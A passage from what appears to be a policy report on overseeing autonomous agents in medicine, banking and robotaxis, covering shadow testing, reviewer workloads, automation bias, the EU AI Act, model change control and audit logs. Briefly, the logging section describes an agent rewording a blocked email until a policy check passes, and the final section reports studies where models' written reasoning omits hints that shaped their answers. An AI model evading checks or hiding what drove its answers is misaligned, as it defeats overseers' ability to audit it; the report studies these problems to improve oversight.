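Simulation is the fastest way to find a bad system. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated drives with the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulation gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. Confirming that a system is very safe is harder, because small errors in the simulator may affect the result more than the failures it is meant to count. The UN has rules on simulator credibility for this reason.

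Shadow running suits the renewal agent well. A clinic with 60 renewals a day could collect 3,000 real cases in 50 working days while its doctors went on making every decision. Where the agent and the doctor disagreed, independent reviewers could decide which was right. The method suits longer tasks less well, because once the agent would have acted differently from the human, the rest of the record no longer applies. Banks can't back-test an agent properly for the same reason. With a robotaxi, the problem arises within seconds, as when the software would have braked and the human driver did not.

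Only staged release shows the consequences of the agent's own actions, and the zero-failure bound can help set the size of each stage. After n cases with no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n. At that rate, the agent would make about 3 serious errors if it handled another n cases alone, and about 12 if it handled 4n. Utah's pilot moves from the first 250 renewals to the next 1,000, which is four times as many. For anticoagulants, a careful regulator would make that stage smaller or keep doctors approving the renewals for longer.

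## Arranging human oversight when nobody approves each step

Requiring doctors' approval for longer protects patients only if the doctors notice the agent's mistakes, and it uses up time the agent was supposed to save. A company that stops approving every step has to decide which actions a person will still see, and whether that will be early enough to prevent harm.

### Five arrangements and the harm each can prevent

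To prevent harm, a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. She has a second or two if a robotaxi is about to hit a cyclist, and a few seconds to stop an instant payment. She has hours to stop a wrongly renewed prescription, because the patient still has to collect the tablets, which may take days to do any damage.

| Arrangement | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it misses |
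|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action beforehand | Any harm she recognises, including irreversible harm | Errors she approves without checking properly, and harm caused by the wait |
| A person approves only actions above a threshold | Large or unusual errors, including irreversible ones | Errors below the threshold, however many there are |
| A person monitors the agent live and can stop it | Harm that builds up over minutes or hours, such as a run of wrong fee waivers | A single fast, irreversible action |
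| A person checks a sample afterwards | Repeats of an error, and harm that the company can still undo | The first irreversible errors, and rare ones outside the sample |
| A person helps remotely when the agent asks | Errors in situations that the agent recognises as difficult and can wait out | Errors the agent makes confidently |

The OCC's framework counts approval beforehand and live monitoring together as human controls, but only approval can reliably stop a single instant payment.

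Companies often require human approval above a certain amount of money, because the amount is easy to check. Whether the action can be reversed is usually a better guide. A customer can move $5,000 back from her own savings account, but she may never recover $50 sent to a stranger. Syed and colleagues define risk tiers partly by reversibility, and put healthcare in the tier for irreversible harm and financial account management in the tier for recoverable harm. But actions within a sector vary too much for one oversight arrangement to suit them all. An extra month of a cholesterol drug, for example, usually does less lasting harm than a payment to a fraudster.

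A company can also give its reviewers more time by delaying the agent's actions. If a bank holds the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours, an employee who checks it the next morning can still cancel it. A clinic could send its renewals to pharmacies in one batch at 5 pm, so that a check at 4 pm can catch errors before they go out. The robotaxi can't wait for a review, so it has to avoid collisions by itself. Live monitoring is of little use without automatic alerts and a quick way to stop the agent, like the kill functions that EU trading firms must have.

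### What a team of reviewers can catch

Suppose a bank's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 100 of them wrong. A software filter holds 200 suspicious actions for review, of which 80 are errors and 120 are correct. Reviewers spend three minutes on each held action and recognise 70% of the errors they see.

Reviewing takes 10 hours a day and catches 56 of the 100 errors. The filter misses 20 of the others, and the reviewers miss 24. Perfect reviewers would still leave 20 errors, and a perfect filter with the same reviewers would leave 30.

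If the number of actions doubles, so does everything else, and the bank must either hire more reviewers or check less thoroughly. The 50% in the last row is a guess at the share of errors reviewers would catch if they hurried.

| Actions a day | What the bank does | Hours of review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reviews every flagged action | 10 | 44 of 100 |
| 20,000 | Doubles the staff | 20 | 88 of 200 |
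| 20,000 | Keeps the same staff, who review half the flagged actions | 10 | 144 of 200 |
| 20,000 | Keeps the same staff, who spend 90 seconds on each | 10 | 120 of 200 |

Doubling the staff only keeps the share of errors constant, so the number of customers harmed still doubles. To keep that number at 44, the bank would have to improve the agent, the filter or the reviewers. With the same staff, hurrying through all the flagged actions is better than skipping half of them, as long as the reviewers still catch more than 35% of the errors.

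Reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 500 hours a day. If the reviewers still caught 70% of errors, they would miss 30, and the bank would pay for 490 more hours of review to catch 14 more errors. They would probably catch a smaller share, because only 1% of all actions are wrong, compared with 40% of flagged actions, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people who searched images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the reviewers' catch rate fell below 56%, reviewing everything would leave more errors than using the filter.

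A real bank wouldn't know most of these numbers. It could measure how many errors its reviewers recognise by planting known errors among the flagged actions, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. It is harder to measure how many errors the filter misses. A random sample of 100 unflagged actions a day would take another five hours to review and would contain an error only about once every five days.

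### A safety driver who stopped watching

The best-known failure of live monitoring happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it identified the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it didn't brake hard because Uber had designed it to rely on the driver in such cases. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in about the last three minutes.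 She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when a machine seems to be working well. Uber had removed a second employee from its test cars and rarely checked the video from the camera pointed at the driver. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on, assuming ideal sensors, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

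In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the backup driver, Vasquez, to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she originally faced a charge of negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. After the crash, Uber adopted better remedies than telling drivers to concentrate. It put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

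### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias has a similar effect on people who are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and real products may be wrong less often, so the size of the effect might differ in a hospital.

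Doctors trained to use AI can still rely on it too much. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken an AI course. Those who received only correct advice scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, also found a sign of overreliance among doctors who received AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient.

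*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than having no advice. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A well-written summary from the renewal agent may therefore make the doctor reviewing it less likely to look for what is missing.

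Human review can still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, with and without an AI's help. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87% to 96%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, a figure that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites as evidence of the limits of oversight, but the clinicians made far fewer errors overall than they did without the AI. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's answer whenever it was likely to mislead could reduce automation bias by about 42%.

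The strongest evidence in favour of oversight comes from breast screening in Sweden. In a trial of more than 105,000 women called MASAI, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, although radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. Like the bank's filter, the AI directed people's attention to the cases most likely to need it. But a radiologist still made the decision on every scan, so the trial doesn't show that an agent could safely act on low-risk cases without one.

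### Losing the skill to take over

Someone who oversees an agent also needs the skill to do its job, and that skill may fade without practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

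The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to establish a lasting loss of skill. Still, a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors is a good reason for a clinic to have its staff handle some renewals without the agent. Those cases would also give the clinic a baseline to compare the agent against.

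### How robotaxi companies use remote staff

Robotaxi companies run their driverless services without a safety driver and rely on remote staff when a car needs help. If a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it typically slows or stops and sends a question or a proposed plan. An employee looks at the camera images, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. The car checks any suggestion against what its sensors detect and decides whether to follow it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, one of seven company letters to Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) says Aurora's driverless trucks pull over safely if nobody answers.

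The table combines the letters with the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the employee, not including the time the employee needs to think.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
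| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, but US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
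| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo disclosed the most about its staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. According to Waymo's letter, about half of them work in the Philippines, with local driving licences, and a US team handles collisions and other complex events. At these staffing levels, staff can spend at most about 106 seconds per ride on average. That supports Waymo's statement that nobody watches each car continuously, but it doesn't show how many rides would fail without help.

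Staffing based on average demand can fall short when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests to remote staff to confirm this. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that staff responded late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

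Staff can also give a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

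Markey's office reasonably concluded that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but if it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no independent basis for rejecting the answer. When a car has stopped for a school bus, Waymo could require two employees to agree before it moves, which would delay the passenger by a few seconds.

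Remote staff can't prevent most collisions, but they can help afterwards. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an employee called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. No federal standard covers remote assistance, so each company decides how many staff it needs and how quickly they must respond.

### What the EU AI Act requires

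The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. This classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, not on how autonomously it acts. Most of these requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

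| Agent | Is it high-risk? | When the oversight duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that decides who qualifies for a personal loan | Yes, because it assesses people's creditworthiness | December 2027 |
| Loan-servicing agent | Probably, if it assesses borrowers' creditworthiness before granting a payment holiday; probably not if it only moves payment dates | December 2027, if high-risk |
| Payments agent | No, because paying bills is not a listed use | Never, under the current list |
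| Renewal agent | Yes, if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess | August 2028 |
| Robotaxi | Vehicle law applies instead, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules | No fixed date |

The payments agent could empty a customer's account and still fall outside the oversight duty. The literal reading of EU device law would put the renewal agent in Class I because it acts alone, so it would not need an independent assessment. It would then not be high-risk as a device and could also avoid the oversight duty.

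Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness alone doesn't prevent it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to intervene, who should be able to work from the logs that the Act separately requires.

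The European Commission does not appear to have published guidance on how Article 14 applies to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that would turn the Act's rules on logging, transparency and oversight into practical requirements. Until the standard is final, companies have to interpret Article 14 themselves.

### Can a company comply without approving every step?

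*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. If they can't, one might conclude that a person has to approve every action beforehand. Instant payments best support this view, because an overseer who sees a payment ten seconds later can no longer override it.

The wording of the Act supports a less demanding reading. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets oversight as the ability to intervene without taking part in every decision, and points out that someone who automatically approves everything provides no real oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose", and proposes pausing the agent only before high-risk actions. For systems that identify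 people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators would hardly have needed this stricter rule if Article 14 already required a person to approve each action.

People can also exercise some oversight before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arrangements made in advance are compatible with Article 14, and that developers may have a duty to support these arrangements if intervening during operation is not effective enough alone. For example, the renewal agent's developer could let each clinic choose which drugs need human approval, so a clinic worried about apixaban could require approval for that drug from the first day.

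The less demanding reading is more convincing, but it doesn't allow a company to drop approval everywhere. If an action could cause irreversible harm before anyone can react, oversight is effective only if the company requires approval, delays the action or removes the agent's permission to take it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads Article 14 as requiring companies to choose the form of oversight case by case, and finds no existing software that enforces that choice while an agent runs. This gap is a serious obstacle for general-purpose agents, because emailing a medical record may be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it. Enforcement is easier for narrow agents, since a bank's payment software, for example, can hold every payment to a new account regardless of why the agent is making it.

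Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. It applies only if no person took part in the decision, whereas the AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively. A bank could therefore satisfy the GDPR rule by having an employee confirm every refusal, but still fail to meet the AI Act's requirement if the employee never overturns a wrong one.

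## Changing an agent after it has been approved

An employee who has overseen an agent for six months knows where it tends to go wrong. If a new model replaces the old one, some of that knowledge is out of date, and so is some of the evidence behind the agent's approval. Approval applies to one version because only that version was tested. The rules for devices, vehicles and banks all allow software to change, but they differ on who decides whether a change needs a new review.

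### Six ways an agent can change

The examples below use the bank's loan-servicing agent.

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The bank trains the model further on last year's messages | The bank or its developer |
| The supplier's foundation model | The supplier updates the model but keeps its name | The supplier, perhaps without notice |
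| The prompt, the agent's standing instructions | "You may offer a payment holiday" becomes "Offer a payment holiday" | Anyone who can edit the instructions |
| A tool | The agent gains access to the repossession system | The bank's engineers |
| Memory | The agent saves notes on past borrowers and consults them later | The agent |
| A setting | The limit for automatic fee waivers rises from $25 to $100 | A manager |

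The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Deleting two words from the prompt could make the agent grant thousands of extra payment holidays, while new weights might alter very few decisions. The same prompt can also work differently on a new model. In 2023 the researchers Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions, partly because the later version was worse at following an instruction to reason step by step.

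### Medicine approves some changes in advance

The maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the modifications, sets out the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and assesses their impact. Plans are available on all three review routes: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

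Suppose a program that screens eye photographs needs to work with a second camera. The description would name the camera. The method would state how many photographs the maker will collect, how it will retrain the program, and what sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach. The impact assessment would cover whether retraining might make the program worse with the first camera, and how the tests would detect this.

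The FDA expects the changes described in a plan to be specific, testable and within the device's intended use. Retraining to improve accuracy and accepting data from new equipment can both qualify. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a major change of intended use still requires a new submission, and so, in general, does a significant change to the plan itself. If a new version fails to meet one of the plan's performance criteria, the maker can't release it under the plan. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance also has to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one produced under the plan, which stops small changes from accumulating across a chain of products.

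For the renewal agent, a plan could cover a reworded question about dizziness, but adding opioids to the drug list would probably need a new submission. A successor foundation model would be harder to cover, because the company would have to describe the change before the supplier had built the model. The company could define the change by the tests the successor must pass for each group of drugs. The FDA's August discussion paper raised the idea of using plans for supplier updates but did not settle whether such a definition would be specific enough. The agency put broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life on its secondary list for fiscal 2026, to be issued only "as resources permit", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA Device Guidance Agenda*.

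### Vehicles need a check at every update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approvals. The regulation counts digital data as software and a change of configuration parameters as part of an update, so it should cover both new network weights and a raised speed setting. If an update affects something an authority approved, the manufacturer has to go back to that authority, which may extend the approval or ask for more tests. A code called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation, identifies the approved software and changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval.

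The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what an over-the-air update is for and what it changes. If the installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

The UN regulations of June 2026 also deal with cars that modify themselves. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) write in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the framework "assumes ADS software will not engage in online, in-vehicle learning" of a kind that alters how the car drives. They call this a prohibition, but learning on the road would be a breach in itself only if the regulations banned it. Under an assumption, the manufacturer would instead struggle to prove that the car was safe, because it would gradually become different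 from the car described in the safety case. For now the result is probably the same, since no manufacturer could easily show an authority that every future version of its car will be safe.

The position allows learning outside the car. A robotaxi company can collect recordings from its fleet, retrain the network in its own data centre and send the updated network to its cars. According to an industry document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each retrained system is a new version that needs validation, assessment and a controlled update under Regulation No. 156.

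Regulators have not settled how large a change must be before they review an agent again. The UN working group's list of future work includes "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A US carmakers' group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), raised a related problem in February when it told NHTSA that the draft was unclear about changing a vehicle's operating limits after certification. A company could let its robotaxi drive at night without changing any code, even if most of its evidence came from daytime driving.

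According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the AI management system proposed by the Netherlands would remove any need to re-approve model updates. That would suit companies that retrain their models every few weeks, but no authority would have to check how each update changed the car's driving.

### Banks decide what counts as material

Banks normally validate a model again after a material change. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a new variable or a shift in its estimates is fairly easy to recognise. SR 26-2 excludes agents, and no federal guidance defines a material change to an agent. Under the EU's firmer rules for trading algorithms, a firm must tell its compliance and risk staff when a system's functions change. A person chosen by senior management must also authorise any substantial update, though the firm has to judge which updates are substantial.

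A bank could set its own rule that a change is material if it gives the agent a new permission, or if the agent acts differently in any serious case when the bank reruns a fixed set of past cases. The first condition would catch new tools and higher limits, and the second would catch many changes to prompts and models.

### A better model that is worse in one rare case

Suppose the supplier of the renewal agent's foundation model releases a successor. The agent handles 60,000 requests a year. With the old model it wrongly renews 240 of them, and with the new one 150. But 1 request in 500 comes from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions a sign of internal bleeding, and the new model misses the sign in 10% of these cases, compared with 2% for the old one.

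There are 120 such patients a year, so missed bleeds rise from about 2 to 12, while other errors fall from about 238 to 138. The new model does less harm overall only if a missed bleed is less than about ten times as bad as the average other error. Many of the other errors would be mistakes like an extra month of a cholesterol drug, so most doctors would probably reject the new model.

The company's third option is to use the new model but send every request for a blood thinner to a doctor. Ordinary code can identify these requests by the drug's name, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model noticing the bleeding.

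The same thing could happen to the other agents. A new driving network might cause fewer collisions but recognise a half-hidden school bus too late. A new model in the loan-servicing agent might resolve more messages but sometimes demand payment from a borrower who has filed for bankruptcy, which US law generally forbids.

| | Renewal agent, if it is an FDA-authorised device with a change plan | Robotaxi approved under R185 | Loan-servicing agent at a US bank |
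|---|---|---|---|
| What to retest | Every test in the plan, with separate results for each group of drugs | The evidence for every claim that depends on the network | A fixed set of old cases, and every kind of message with legal consequences |
| Whom to tell | Users, through the labelling, and the FDA if the change is outside the plan | The vehicle's user, and the authority if the update affects the approval | The agent's owner, the validators and compliance staff; usually nobody outside the bank |
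| What the rare failure means | The new version misses a pass mark, so the plan doesn't permit its release | A claim in the safety case is false until the manufacturer fixes the fault or narrows the operating limits | Managers decide about the model, but they can't waive bankruptcy law |

Parts that don't use the model need less work. The renewal agent's fixed drug list doesn't change with the model, so the company only has to check that the agent still can't get around it.

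*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes analysing what a change affects, then running new tests and revising the safety argument. Its case study is an end-to-end driving system from Wayve. The analysis can rule out very few effects of a change to such a system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that the safety argument never be invalid after deployment, so the manufacturer would have to correct the school bus claim before releasing the update.

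### Regression tests and rolling back

A regression test reruns cases that the old version handled correctly, to check that the new one still does. A random sample would probably not reveal the renewal agent's problem. Only about 6 of 3,000 ordinary requests would involve signs of bleeding, and the new model would have a 53% chance of getting all 6 right. The sample could not reliably confirm the average improvement either, because the difference between 12 errors for the old model and 7 or 8 for the new one could easily be due to chance. A set of 150 bleeding cases would be far more informative, since the old model should miss about 3 and the new one about 15.

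The test set catches errors involving bleeding only if somebody thought to include bleeding. The company should add every past incident to the set and run the new model in shadow mode alongside the old one. Cases where the two models disagree may include failures nobody had listed.

Relying on spotting the problem after release is risky. At 12 missed bleeds a year, the first would occur after about a month on average, and the company might never hear of it. The company should therefore decide before release what would make it roll back the new model. A single missed bleed should be enough for it to start sending blood thinner requests to doctors that day. Restoring the old model for everyone is a separate decision, because it would bring back about 100 other errors a year.

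Rolling back is also a change, so the company needs to rehearse it. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses when they removed the new code from seven servers. An old model may not work with a tool that engineers have since altered, and it will read any notes the new model left in the agent's memory.

### Pinned versions and retired models

A company can often avoid silent updates by pinning the version, which means requesting one dated release of the foundation model instead of whichever is newest. Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the supplier might still change a safety filter or the software that runs the model. Running a short set of test cases every day can detect some of these changes.

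Pinning also works only while the supplier keeps the old version running. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A clinic that handles 60 renewals a day would need ten weeks for a shadow run of 3,000, so it could not finish within 60 days of the notice. If the change needed a new 510(k), the FDA usually aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

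Companies can negotiate longer notice or start testing each successor model when it comes out. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers. No supplier can retire that model, but the company has to maintain it and it may perform worse. If no tested replacement is ready by the retirement date, the safe choice is to return the work to people, which requires enough trained staff.

### The cost of leaving an agent alone

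Strict control of changes keeps known faults in use while the company tests the repair. In the renewal example, the old model makes seven or eight more wrong renewals each month than the new one would. Slow approval also encourages companies to save up fixes and release them together, and twenty changes are harder to test together than one change alone.

A repair can introduce a new fault. The FDA usually doesn't require a new submission for a change that only returns software to its cleared specification. This suits a coding error in a dose calculator better than a fault in a neural network, because retraining the network to recognise bleeding could affect how it responds to dizziness.

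A company can often avoid rushing an update by withdrawing the faulty function at once and testing the repair at normal speed. The renewal agent can stop handling blood thinners, and the robotaxi can avoid school routes. The case for a fast update is strongest when the function can't be withdrawn on its own, as with a fault in how the robotaxi brakes for pedestrians. Even then, the company could take the cars off the road, though passengers might switch to human drivers who crash more often.

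### When behaviour changes but the software doesn't

Memory is the hardest case for all of these rules. Suppose the loan-servicing agent saves a note that several borrowers who mentioned a divorce paid in full after it refused them a payment holiday. Months later, it retrieves the note and refuses another divorced borrower, even though its weights, prompt, tools and settings have not changed since the bank approved it. A model's behaviour can also change within a single conversation through in-context learning, in which it picks up a pattern from the text it is given. If that text contains ten earlier replies that each waived a fee, the model may become more likely to waive the next one.

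The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds it unresolved whether gradual drift through memory, without retraining, can count as a series of such changes. It proposes continuous monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment. It also proposes a threshold for substantial modification, based on the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, which treats a modification as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. As the paper recognises, the threshold would also have to measure behaviour, because saving a note to memory takes no training.

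UN Regulation No. 156 has a similar gap, since it defines an update as a package that upgrades software, and a car can remember something new without receiving a package. The assumption about in-vehicle learning could cover memory, but read literally it might also cover a robotaxi that remembers a blocked street and takes another route an hour later, which regulators probably don't want to stop. Draft UN text on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers re-evaluate the safety argument wherever they detect drift, whatever its cause.

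A more practical distinction is whether information from one case changes how the agent treats somebody else. An agent that remembers a borrower is paid on the 28th is using her information to serve her. But if it refuses her because of what other borrowers did, it has in effect adopted a new lending policy, which the bank should review as it would a new prompt. The bank could enforce this distinction by giving each borrower a separate memory and letting only employees add notes that apply to everyone.

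Separate memories can still drift, and an agent with an empty memory may behave differently from one with real notes, so the bank should run its regression tests with real notes loaded. It should also keep dated copies of the memory that it can restore. Wiping the memory is simpler, but the agent would then lose information such as a borrower's request not to be contacted at work.

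## Keeping records from which an agent's actions can be reconstructed

An auditor investigating a disputed action has to establish what the agent perceived, which version ran, which instructions and permissions applied, what the agent did, and why. The auditor could ask an employee to explain her decision, but a language model asked months later would write a plausible explanation without remembering the case. The auditor therefore depends on records made at the time. For example, a dated copy of the agent's memory may be the only way to find out why it refused someone a loan months earlier.

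Even a long log can be useless if it lacks one field. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Auditable Agents*. Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every payment over $1,000. If its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Logs also need to record failed attempts. If a policy check blocked an agent's email and the agent reworded it until it passed, a log of successful actions would show only an ordinary email.

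### What the law requires companies to keep

Most US cars have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds before a crash. Federal rules have long required five seconds of this data from cars that have a recorder, and a 2024 amendment lengthens that to 20. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a different recorder for automated lane keeping. It logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, which helps to establish whether a person or the software was driving. California's rule on sensor data covers more of what the car detected, but it applies only after a collision, so the data would not have to be kept if a robotaxi illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

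US brokers must record each order under SEC Rule 17a-3 and preserve the record under Rule 17a-4. The record shows the terms, the account, the times and who entered the order. If the customer enters the order herself online, the broker notes that instead of naming who entered it. An agent that logs in with her password would appear in the broker's records as the customer.

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant, at least on request, specific reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to AI. The duty is in Regulation B and still applies, as Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*.

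A medical record usually contains the patient's history, the prescription and the prescriber's name, often with a note of the reasons. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It states their purposes, such as tracing how the system worked and monitoring it after release, but for most systems it doesn't specify what fields the logs must contain.

| Record | How long the company must keep it | What it leaves unanswered |
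|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | No general period | What the car perceived, its version, its operating limits and why it acted |
| UN recorder for automated lane keeping | National law decides; Germany requires deletion after six months, or three years if there was an accident | What the car perceived, and most of why it acted |
| California sensor data | Three years after a collision | Version, operating limits and why |
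| Broker's order records | Three years for orders, six for ledgers | What the agent perceived, its version, its permissions and why |
| Reasons for refusing credit | 25 months for consumer loans | Version, permissions and much of what the agent read |
| US medical record | State law decides, commonly five to ten years for adults | Version, permissions, and anything the agent read but didn't write down |
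| EU AI Act logs | At least six months | Possibly any of the five, depending on what the developer logs |

These rules work best for recording what happened. Only the UN recorder must record the software version, although this is among the easiest things to log. The payments agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act would not require its developer to log anything.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

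Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could save this text as its record of why the agent acted. But the text can omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then chooses B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. He searched both the reasoning text and the final answer for words related to the hint.

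| Where the hint appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
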